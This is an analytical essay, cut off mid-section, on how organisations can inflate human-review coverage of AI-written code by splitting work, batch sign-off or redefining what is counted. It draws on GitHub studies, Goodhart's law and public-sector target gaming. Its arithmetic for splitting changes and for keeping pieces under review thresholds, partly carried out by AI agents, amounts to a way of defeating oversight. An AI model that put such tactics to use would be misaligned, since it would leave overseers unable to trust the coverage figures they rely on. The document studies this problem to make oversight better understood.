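# How organisations can inflate human review coverage of AI work by changing what is counted

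## What a review coverage figure counts

Review coverage is the number of reviewed items in a body of work divided by the total number of items. In software engineering, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) defined it as "the proportion of changes that have been code reviewed", where a change is one proposed edit to a codebase. The code-hosting site GitHub calls a change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. An organisation can calculate the same ratio for insurance decisions, bank alerts or anything else it can count.

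Companies and public bodies now use AI to produce a good deal of work, and they may report review coverage, the percentage of that work people have reviewed, when a regulator or customer asks whether people still check it. An organisation can raise this figure by reviewing more, but it can also do so with no extra reviewing, by dividing the work into many small items that reviewers approve quickly (splitting), applying one approval to many items at once (batch sign-off), or removing a category of unreviewed work from the total (exclusion). Each of these three methods exploits a choice about how to count that someone has to make before calculating the percentage.

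### The counting rule

The counting unit is whatever counts as one item, such as a change, a line of code, a decision or a case. The choice of unit matters because items differ in size. If reviewers read the short changes and skip the long ones, coverage will be high when counted in changes and low when counted in lines, and both figures will be correct.

The review event is the recorded act that makes an item count as reviewed, such as a click on an approval button, a written comment or a signature on a form. Organisations also have to decide whose act qualifies, because an AI reviewer can leave comments and the person who asked for the work may also approve it. The record shows only that the act took place. To measure scrutiny, the attention reviewers give to the work, organisations need other evidence, such as reading time, the share of the content read and the errors caught.

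The population is all the items counted in the denominator. A software company might include every change written by its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), only the changes it merges into the product, or only those that touch systems its customers depend on. Unit, event and population together make up the counting rule, and two companies that both report 80% under different rules may have very different review practices.

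McIntosh and colleagues measured coverage separately from participation, the degree to which reviewers get involved, and their results support the distinction. They modelled the defects found in the six months after each of four releases from three open-source projects. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a component, and low participation with up to five. Coverage had significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. These are correlations in code that people wrote years before coding agents, but they fit the common-sense view that an approval given with little engagement is not worth much.

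### Why AI work raises the stakes

AI changes both how much there is to check and who is available to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, provides terms for describing this. It is about using AI to do AI research, but the terms also apply to other work. The paper defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets.

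Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It may free researchers from routine coding and leave them more time to review, and AI systems leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But automated researchers also work faster and produce more code, experiments and decisions that need review. A company may employ fewer researchers as it automates, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase that they need to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that an organisation with plenty of qualified reviewers may still skip reviews because of their cost or out of negligence.

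A coverage figure counts review events, however much oversight each one involved. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track defects in AI output by the level of oversight it received, but note that companies may define human review inconsistently, with one meaning a quick glance and another a detailed audit. They raise this as an obstacle to comparing companies. It applies just as much to one company over time, if its reviewers start with detailed audits and end up only glancing at the work before pressing the same button.

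### One dataset, several coverage figures

Public data from GitHub show how much the counting rule can change a coverage figure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI coding agents had submitted to repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). The changes come from AIDev, a large public collection of agents' work on GitHub. The researchers checked each change for review comments and noted whether humans, AI agents or both had written them.

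They also wanted to compare agents' changes with people's, so they ran a second analysis on the 9,616 agent-written changes in repositories for which AIDev also holds a sample of human-written ones. Their counts yield six coverage figures for agents' work:

| A change counts as reviewed if it has | All 33,596 changes | The 9,616 changes in repositories with sampled human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
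| any recorded review, by a human or an AI agent | 38.6% | 71.1% |
| a review involving at least one human | 15.9% | 30.1% |
| a review by humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% |

All the figures in the table come from the same records, yet the highest is about eighteen times the lowest. The rows differ in which event counts as a review, and the columns differ in which changes are included. The narrower population leaves out 23,980 changes, only about 26% of which had any recorded review, so coverage of the rest is much higher. Duma and colleagues had a sound reason to narrow the population, since a fair comparison needs agents and people working in the same repositories. That reason would not justify a company quoting 71.1% as the coverage of all its agents' work.

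How often agents' changes are reviewed compared with people's depends on which reviews are counted. In those shared repositories, 65.5% of human-written changes had some recorded review, 30.8% had a review involving a human, and 16.5% had only human review. Compared with those changes, agents' changes had some recorded review slightly more often, a review involving a human about equally often, and only human review roughly a third as often.

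The category "a review involving a human" includes more than criticism of the code. Of the human comments on agents' changes, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, and another 7% were commands to automated testing and similar tools. The researchers classed the remaining 65% as human review, a class that includes "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. They tried to separate substantive remarks from procedural ones but gave up, even with the full text available, because the two overlapped too much and the people labelling the comments kept disagreeing. A dashboard that counts comments will not separate them reliably either.

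The study also undercounts review. A maintainer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count that change as unreviewed because they cannot distinguish it from one that nobody opened. They state that missing comments do not prove missing oversight. Their figures measure recorded review, which may be far less than the reading that took place. McIntosh and colleagues had a similar problem in 2014. They could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of those in the office suite LibreOffice to a review, and they dropped both projects rather than treat the missing links as missing reviews.

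When one paper cites another's coverage figure, it can easily misstate which event was counted. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the fixes that follow agents' changes, cites Duma and colleagues for the finding that 61.4% of agents' changes have no record of human review. That figure is the share with no recorded review of any kind, and the share with no recorded human involvement is 84%. Nobody stood to gain from the error, but it makes human coverage look more than twice as high as the data show.

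*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) applies a different rule to AIDev and gets a much higher figure. It starts from 11,048 agent-written changes that maintainers had merged or rejected in repositories with at least 500 stars. It removes the 1,249 without any human comment and describes the other 9,799, or 89%, as human-reviewed, compared with 15.9% in Duma and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may well arise because more popular repositories review more. But if the 500-star changes are a subset of the 100-star set, as the thresholds suggest, the two studies must also count different things as comments, because 9,799 changes with a human comment cannot fit among the 5,350 that Duma and colleagues found. Perhaps one study searched the general discussion under a change and the other only the remarks on its code.

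A coverage figure also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed a different collection of GitHub changes and found that for 40.1% of the agent-written ones, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding share for human-written changes was 21.5%. One can see that developer either as an independent reviewer checking code that somebody else wrote or as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible, and the choice between them determines whether agent-written changes count as getting more or less independent review than human-written ones.

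In their data, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written changes. The changes in AIDev date from 2025, so the low figures that Duma and colleagues report may reflect an early period of carelessness that has since passed, at least in open-source projects.

### A reported review mandate at Amazon

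Open-source maintainers choose what to review, but a company's management can make review compulsory. Press reports in March 2026 described such a rule at Amazon after a series of outages on its retail site. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a Financial Times account of an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure. According to that account, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

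In a public statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools (an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki) and that none had involved AI-written code.

Other reports from the same weeks suggest that Amazon tightened review somewhat. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cited internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV relayed a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews before deployment on 335 critical systems. These accounts need not contradict the denial, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system applies whether or not the engineer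 used AI. Whether Amazon ever adopted the narrower sign-off rule remains in dispute.

As reported, though, the rule is a useful example. Its unit is a change, its event is a senior engineer's sign-off, and its population is AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Somebody has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason to say that theirs doesn't. If no change in that population can ship without a sign-off, coverage of shipped changes is always 100%, whether the senior engineers spend an hour on each change or ten seconds.

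Amazon's engineering leaders seem aware of the general problem. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an October memo to the company's engineers. The memo acknowledges that teams have measured themselves by counts of code changes and reviews, and calls such metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. It also reports that these metrics have so far correlated well with the results Amazon cares about, which may help explain why managers keep using them.

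### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented company. In one week its AI agents produce 200 changes of 200 lines each, or 40,000 lines. Human reviewers read 50 of these changes from start to finish, spend an hour on each, and record an approval when they are done. The unit is a change, the event is a recorded approval, and the population is all 200 changes, so

coverage = 50 / 200 = 25%.

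Every change is the same length, so coverage is the same when counted in lines. Reviewers have read 10,000 of the 40,000 lines. They read everything they approve, so for now the figure is a fair guide to scrutiny, which totals 50 hours a week.

If the agents doubled their output to 400 changes and the reviewers still worked 50 hours, coverage would fall to 12.5% even though nobody had become less careful. Chan and colleagues describe this growth in oversight demand. A company can therefore look worse on this measure simply because its agents have become more productive.

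If management set a target of 80% in the earlier example of 200 changes a week, reviewers would have to cover 160 changes, 110 more than they do now. At an hour per change, that would take another 110 hours a week, or nearly three more full-time reviewers at 40 hours a week each. A company that reaches 80% by changing its counting rule avoids this extra work.

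## Why targets lead organisations to change what is counted

The invented company's managers could avoid the extra 110 hours of reviewing a week by agreeing on a new counting rule, which might take an afternoon. The argument that organisations will be drawn to the afternoon's work has four premises:

1. Somebody rewards a high coverage figure or requires one.
2. Reviewers' time is scarce, so real reviewing is expensive.
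3. The organisation that reports the figure also writes the counting rule.
4. Outsiders see only the ratio, without the rule or any evidence of scrutiny.

If all four conditions hold, changing the rule is the easiest way to reach the target, so people have an incentive to do it. Whether they act on it depends on what they think of the practice and what happens to those who get caught. They can do it without being dishonest. A manager choosing between two defensible definitions of a change will probably find the arguments for the one that puts the team over its target a little more persuasive.

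### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea is much older than AI coding. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the American psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first and the British economist Charles Goodhart with noticing it independently. Goodhart's 1975 paper was about monetary policy. In its original form, Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that this happens because people behave differently once they know that somebody will use their data to control them.

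Campbell's version concerns social statistics. The more decision-makers rely on an indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. For review coverage, the two effects would be an inflated figure and worse reviewing.

In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates this with a rat-extermination programme in French colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Counting approval clicks as reviews has the same weakness, because a reviewer can click "approve" without reading the work carefully.

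The resulting harm can vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), the highest scores can come mostly from the gap, and pursuing them can make things worse. In the invented company, the weak law would apply if a new counting rule raised coverage while reviewers still read for 50 hours a week. The strong law would apply if the higher coverage also led managers to think they could cut those hours.

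### A model of divided attention

Economists have a standard model of how people respond when an employer can measure only part of their job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe an employer, the principal, and a worker, the agent, who divides effort among several tasks. The worker chooses efforts t = (t₁, ..., tₙ) at a personal cost C(t), and these efforts bring the employer benefits B(t). The employer cannot see the efforts and relies on noisy signals of them,

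x = μ(t) + ε,

where μ(t) is what the signals would be without noise and ε is the noise. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate on each signal. If α is the list of bonus rates, the worker chooses efforts to maximise

αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

The employer's benefit B(t) does not appear in this expression, so it affects the worker's choice only to the extent that the signals and bonus rates reflect it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then concentrate on the case where the worker's cost depends only on total attention, so that a bigger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. The employer sets the bonus rates to maximise

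B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals, so the last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck. They show that a bonus for one activity becomes less attractive the harder it is to measure the other activities competing for the worker's time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus at all, even when good measures of some of the work exist. Their example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would push aside curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

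Approvals are easy to count, but it is hard to measure how carefully reviewers checked each change. If the invented company paid its reviewers per approval, they could approve 160 changes in their existing 50 hours by spending just under 19 minutes on each instead of an hour. Coverage would reach 80% under the original counting rule.

Reviewing less thoroughly is different from changing what counts, but the model can represent both. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a performance measure may also respond to activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounting figures. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke build on this in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011). In their version, each unit of effort on a task adds m to the measure and v to the organisation's real goal, and e units of effort cost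 ½ce². Someone who cares only about the measure maximises me − ½ce² and so chooses e = m/c, whereas the organisation would want e = v/c.

Courty and Marschke sort the undesirable responses into three categories by the values of m, v and c. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to review coverage.

| Response | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal misallocation | v and c are positive, but m differs from v | Reviewers approve more changes and read each one less closely |
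| Accounting manipulation | m is positive; v and c are zero | Managers start counting changes where they used to count lines |
| Gaming | m is positive, and the response harms the goal, uses up resources or both | Engineers spend time cutting up changes in ways that make them no easier to review |

Courty and Marschke distinguish accounting manipulation from gaming because the remedies differ, although most people would call both "gaming". Pure accounting manipulation wastes nothing directly, and anyone who knew its size could discount the figure, but a regulator who sees only the ratio cannot work out the discount.

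### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In its basic set-up, a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M.

The regressional variant can occur without bad behaviour. If M equals G plus random noise, choosing high values of M also means choosing high values of the noise. A customer who buys only from suppliers reporting at least 80% coverage will get some with careful reviewers and some with generous counting rules, even if no supplier chose its rule with that customer in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

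In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selection pushes a metric into a range where its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, if review coverage is linked to defects in projects where reviewers choose what to read, that link may disappear in a company where reviewers have to approve everything.

The causal variant arises when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. One form is metric manipulation, in which somebody changes the metric directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

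The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story (possibly untrue) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. In the formal version, the regulator rewards the metric, and the agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed constant.

As long as a company always counts in the same way, its reported coverage rises and falls with the amount of reviewing it does, and a regulator has little reason to ask about the counting unit. Once the regulator rewards coverage, the company can gain by changing the unit. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as an adversarial effect that works through metric manipulation. If no outside regulator is involved, and the managers who set the counting rule also use the figure to run the company, the effect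 is closer to the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the managers have made a measure they depend on less reliable.

The scheme doesn't fit perfectly, because it treats the metric as a fixed function of the state of the world. It describes splitting well, since the company changes the work while the counting rule stays the same. But a company that switches from counting lines to counting changes replaces the function and leaves the work alone, while still calling the result "coverage". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. Both of these manoeuvres fall inside it, though they are quite different. The essay also questions whether the regressional variant has much to do with Goodhart's original law.

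The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies similar reasoning on a much larger scale in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expects machine learning to increase society's ability to "get what we can measure", and warns that this could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe. That forecast concerns powerful AI systems across a whole society, but a single organisation can have an incentive to inflate review coverage even without such systems.

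### Job-training agencies that chose when to count

Some of the best measurements of this behaviour come from a US government programme. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained economically disadvantaged people for work. The Department of Labor gave the centres considerable freedom and gave modest budget increases to those that scored well on its performance measures. In the early years, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre formally closed their case. The centre could close a case on any day within 90 days of the end of training.

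In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke examined how centres used this freedom. They had records from a national evaluation of the programme, including when trainees finished, when they found or lost jobs and when the centre closed their cases. Centres tended to close a case immediately if the trainee already had a job. Otherwise, they waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out.

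This timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% with no extra training. Centres could do this without inventing any jobs, because they decided when each person entered the count and could wait for a day when that person was employed.

At the end of the year, centres also had to choose when to close the cases of recent trainees who were still unemployed. Suppose a centre needs a 64% employment rate to earn its award. It has closed 100 cases this year, 66 of them with a job, and has 20 unemployed trainees whose cases are still open. If it closes three of those cases, its rate is 66/103, or 64.1%, and it still gets the award. Closing a fourth would lower the rate to 63.5%, so it should close three and carry 17 into next year. A centre with 80 successes out of 100 can close all 20 and stay above the standard. A centre with only 60 has already missed the award, so it should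 also close all 20 to keep them from lowering next year's rate.

Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data. For trainees who finished in the last three months of the year, centres well above or well below their standard closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner. Centres are unlikely to have done this for the trainees' benefit, since a trainee's needs do not depend on how close the centre is to its award.

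The timing also seems to have harmed training. Trainees' earnings gains were lower at the centres that used it most, and lower for people who received training in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were also more likely to cut training short. Courty and Marschke conclude that staff were spending time on the figures that they would otherwise have spent on training. The comparison between centres is not conclusive, because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and watch its figures closely, but the June results also suggest that the timing harmed training.

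They later tested Goodhart's law more directly by looking at what happened when the Department of Labor introduced new measures. If people manipulate a measure, its correlation with the real goal should fall after the organisation starts rewarding it. Their chapter in the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues reports some evidence consistent with such a fall.

### Targets in the English health service

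Bevan and Hood studied a larger system with harsher consequences. From 2001 the English health service published a star rating for each of its organisations, known as trusts, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of trusts that scored badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared the official results with what auditors, inspectors, doctors and patients had reported, but did not run an experiment.

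Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "Category A" calls, meaning immediately life-threatening emergencies, within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" their response times. A graph of response times normally tails off fairly smoothly, but at these trusts it had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking eight or less. Trusts also classified calls differently, with some logging fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as Category A and others more than 50%, so two trusts that reached the same percentage on time might have been counting very different sets of calls.

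Some hospitals responded to waiting-time targets by changing what they counted. One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours. Inspectors reported that one hospital trust had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as "beds", which changed what qualified as an admission. Another target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, so those patients were not counted until then.

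In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but 77% of patients surveyed said they had. That 19-point gap is large, although patients may misremember how long they waited. In the worst example of harm, a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

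Yet the targets also seem to have worked. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an account of Bevan's research by the LSE, Bevan's university, had no doubt that the approach worked, because waiting times "duly fell, sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood are more cautious and say that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real. A target can improve a service and also corrupt the figures about it, so evidence that a company gamed its review target would not prove that the target had done no good.

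### Objections to the premises

Professional norms may stop people from acting on the incentive. Many engineers would be ashamed to approve code they had not read. Bevan and Hood allow for such motives when they divide health service providers into four types. "Saints" volunteer their own failings, and "honest triers" neither advertise nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the system's goals but will game it if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to cover their tracks. Bevan and Hood's saints include St George's, a hospital trust that twice drew attention to poor results in its own transplant programme and suspended the work itself.

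In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations were found to have gamed their targets, but the checks were too patchy to show how many of the rest were honest. Bevan and Hood also suspect that norms weaken over time, as honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A norm of reading code carefully may not help anyone decide which changes belong in the denominator, particularly if the person who prepares the report never reviews code.

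People can also have a reason to inflate a figure that never leaves the company, because the incentive comes from the reward attached to the figure, whoever reads it. Teams report to managers, and managers to executives, so inside a large company the people who read a figure may know as little about it as an outsider would. Courty and Marschke's chapter describes studies from private business in which executives shifted the timing of reported income to meet annual bonus thresholds, and in which companies' sales varied more at the end of the financial year, when they calculated their salespeople's bonuses. A coverage figure that affects nobody's pay, promotion or reputation is an exception, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed wages is in effect a case for keeping some measures that way.

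Outsiders could write the counting rule instead. The job-training programme is a good test of this because the Department of Labor wrote its rule. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces what happened. Under an earlier programme, centres could close cases whenever they liked, and some kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact. The department responded with the 90-day limit, which the centres exploited as described above. In 1990 the department began to phase in measures of employment over the three months after a case closed.

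Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at 13 centres about those newer measures. Of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions, nine said that case managers had started to monitor people until the end of the three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. The administrators said they had no further contact after that. From 1998 a new law moved the measurement date to six months. Each revision left less room for manipulation, but the department took years to discover each problem, because local staff always understood the measures better than the people who designed them. The argument therefore holds even when somebody else writes the rule, as long as the organisation has some discretion in applying it.

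Getting caught can have severe consequences, as it did for the insurer Cigna when reporters described its doctors' batch denials, and for TD Bank when US authorities penalised it for leaving transactions unmonitored. But the risk deters people only if they think somebody will look. Bevan and Hood describe nine hospital trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. In five of the nine cases, the adjustments came to light only after outsiders applied pressure. When auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. No one checked the data systematically, which Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole".

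Concern for reputation also deters redefinition less than it deters lying. Inventing approvals falsifies a company's records, whereas a company that switches from counting lines to counting changes can truthfully say that many others count changes too. The argument therefore depends largely on the assumption that outsiders see only the ratio. If they could see the counting rule and its history, they could ask why it changed, and a company would gain much less by changing it.

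### The evidence from AI work

For AI-written code, survey evidence supports the premises fairly well. The most detailed figures come from a November survey by LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe human reviewers cannot keep up, so the workload figures deserve some caution.

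According to an earlier LeadDev report, 57% of organisations require manual review of all AI-generated code, which amounts to a coverage target of 100%. A company cannot reach that target by splitting work into more items, because reviewers would have to approve every one. To reach it by changing what is counted, the company would have to count a lighter check as a review or leave some of the work out of the total.

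Reviewers also seem to be short of time. In the November survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said changes had become larger. In April, LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) had already called manual review the bottleneck.

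Most organisations have left themselves plenty of discretion. Only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisation applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it left the matter to each team. These answers are about how people review, and a company with excellent reviewing standards could still have a vague rule for counting reviews. But where each team decides what a review involves, a company-wide coverage figure adds together events that may have little in common.

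The survey also suggests that developers often approve code they don't fully understand. 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Many of these companies could still accurately report high review coverage.

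Few of the respondents' organisations could give an outsider much more than their review coverage ratio. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users, and 24% said it tracks no review metrics, so that last group currently has no coverage figure to inflate. Not every company wants a high figure. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. He said the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces and sends engineers' work to a human reviewer if they ship risky changes without asking for one.

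None of this is direct evidence of gaming. Neither Kerner's account of the survey nor the GitHub studies by Duma and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues include a case of an organisation deliberately changing its counting rule to raise its human review coverage of AI work. The GitHub studies could hardly have found one, since GitHub records who commented on a change but not what a company later told its customers or why it chose a particular denominator. Courty and Marschke could identify manipulation in job training because they knew the award rules in detail and when centres closed each case. To do the same for AI work, researchers would need a company's counting rules, the dates it changed them and the targets it faced at the time.

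## Splitting work into many small approved items

If coverage is measured as the share of changes that humans review, a one-line spelling correction counts as much as a 2,000-line feature. An organisation can therefore raise its coverage by adding trivial changes that reviewers approve in seconds, or by splitting the changes they already review into pieces that count separately.

### The arithmetic

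Suppose reviewers have read R of N items and the target is t. If the organisation adds n trivial items and reviewers approve all of them, coverage becomes

(R + n) / (N + n).

Setting this equal to t gives R + n = tN + tn, and therefore

n = (tN − R) / (1 − t).

In the invented company, R is 50, N is 200 and t is 0.8, so n = (160 − 50) / 0.2 = 550. With 550 trivial changes, coverage is 600/750, or 80%. That is five times the 110 extra reviews the company would need if it reviewed existing changes instead, because each trivial change also enlarges the total. At ten seconds each, the 550 approvals still take only about an hour and a half, compared with 110 hours for the real reviews.

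The company would need 1,300 trivial changes to reach 90% and 14,800 to reach 99%. It could never reach 100% this way, because the 150 unread changes would still be in the total.

The company can also get to 80% without adding any work. If it cuts each reviewed change into k pieces and leaves the unread changes whole, coverage is kR / (N − R + kR). Setting this equal to t gives

k = t(N − R) / (R(1 − t)) = (0.8 × 150) / (50 × 0.2) = 12.

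Splitting each of the 50 reviewed changes into 12 pieces of about 17 lines produces 600 approved items, and the 150 unread changes bring the total to 750. Reviewers have still read 10,000 of the 40,000 original lines, so coverage counted in lines stays at 25%.

Splitting raises the coverage figure only if the company divides reviewed changes more finely than unread ones. If it split all 200 changes into 12 pieces each, 600 of the 2,400 items would be reviewed, which is still 25%. Uneven splitting can happen without anyone planning it. If agents submit work in a mixture of sizes and busy reviewers pick the shortest items first, the small pieces get approved while the long changes wait.

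### Why agents make splitting cheap

A developer who splits a large change by hand has to work out which parts can stand alone, describe each one and keep them consistent while colleagues edit the same files. An agent can do most of this from a single instruction. It can also produce trivial changes on demand, such as correcting comments, renaming variables or updating the version numbers of outside software. Writing 550 such changes by hand would have taken a lot of dull work, and few managers would have paid for it.

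Combining the pieces can still take a lot of work. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO that tried to split an enormous change that included a dashboard rewrite. The first piece could not go in without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Conflicts multiplied as developers edited the same files, and by the end of the week the main version of the code was broken. Unrelated trivial changes avoid most of these problems, so a company that cared only about its coverage figure would probably do better to add them than to split connected work.

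Managers may welcome a rising number of changes for reasons unrelated to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites about 25% more changes from business users of one setting as evidence of higher output, but does not give the size of those changes. But companies show no sign yet of splitting work on a large scale, and most respondents to the LeadDev survey said changes were getting larger.

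### Keeping each piece below a threshold

Splitting can also keep work away from reviewers. Suppose the invented company requires review only for changes longer than 100 lines, and counts only those changes in the population. Its agents then submit each of the 150 unread changes as two pieces of 100 lines. None of the 300 pieces needs review, the population shrinks to the 50 changes that reviewers read, and coverage is 100%.

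If the population still included every change, the same split would lower coverage to 50/350, or 14%. Someone trying to raise coverage by adding easy approvals wants small items to count, while someone using a size threshold wants them excluded. The person using the threshold may only want to avoid waiting for a reviewer and not care about the coverage figure.

The best evidence on thresholds comes from public contracts. Governments commonly let officials use a simpler procedure for small purchases, which gives officials a reason to keep a contract's value just under the limit. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which companies could compete for contracts below certain values. They found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, more clearly for construction and services than for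 goods. English ambulance response times show a similar spike at the eight-minute target.

Bunching shows that officials manipulated contract values, but not whether they split a purchase into several contracts or wrote a lower value on a single one. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish the two using Colombian records from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian buyers estimate a contract's value themselves, and two thresholds determine which of three kinds of auction they must hold. The thresholds depend on the buyer's annual budget category, so buyers with nearly the same budget can face different limits. In 2019, the lower threshold was $7,112 for buyers in the smallest category and $11,000 for those in the next.

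The researchers compared similar buyers on either side of these budget lines. They also checked for splitting by searching for contracts from the same buyer with similar dates, types, values and durations. Lowering the estimated value was the main form of manipulation at the lower threshold, while splitting seemed to be the main one at the upper threshold. In software, the equivalent of lowering the value might be labelling a risky change as routine, or leaving out some files when calculating the change's length.

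Avoiding the stricter procedure did not always make things worse. Around the lower threshold in Colombia, manipulation did not affect the number of bids or how often the same companies won, and buyers paid less. This is weak evidence about the harm from splitting, since buyers there mostly lowered the value of a purchase instead of splitting it. Ivars and Olave Cruz note that research elsewhere conflicts. They list Palguta and Pertold's study among those that found worse outcomes, and a study from Italy among those that found better ones. In some cases the rule may have required more procedure than the purchase needed. A review threshold could likewise require more review than some changes need, and engineers who split those changes to avoid it might do little damage, but the coverage figure would not show whether this was the case.

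### How OSHA weighted its inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, long used the number of completed inspections as its main measure of enforcement. This count created "an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections", according to *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* (Kapust, 2019), a memo to the agency's regional administrators.

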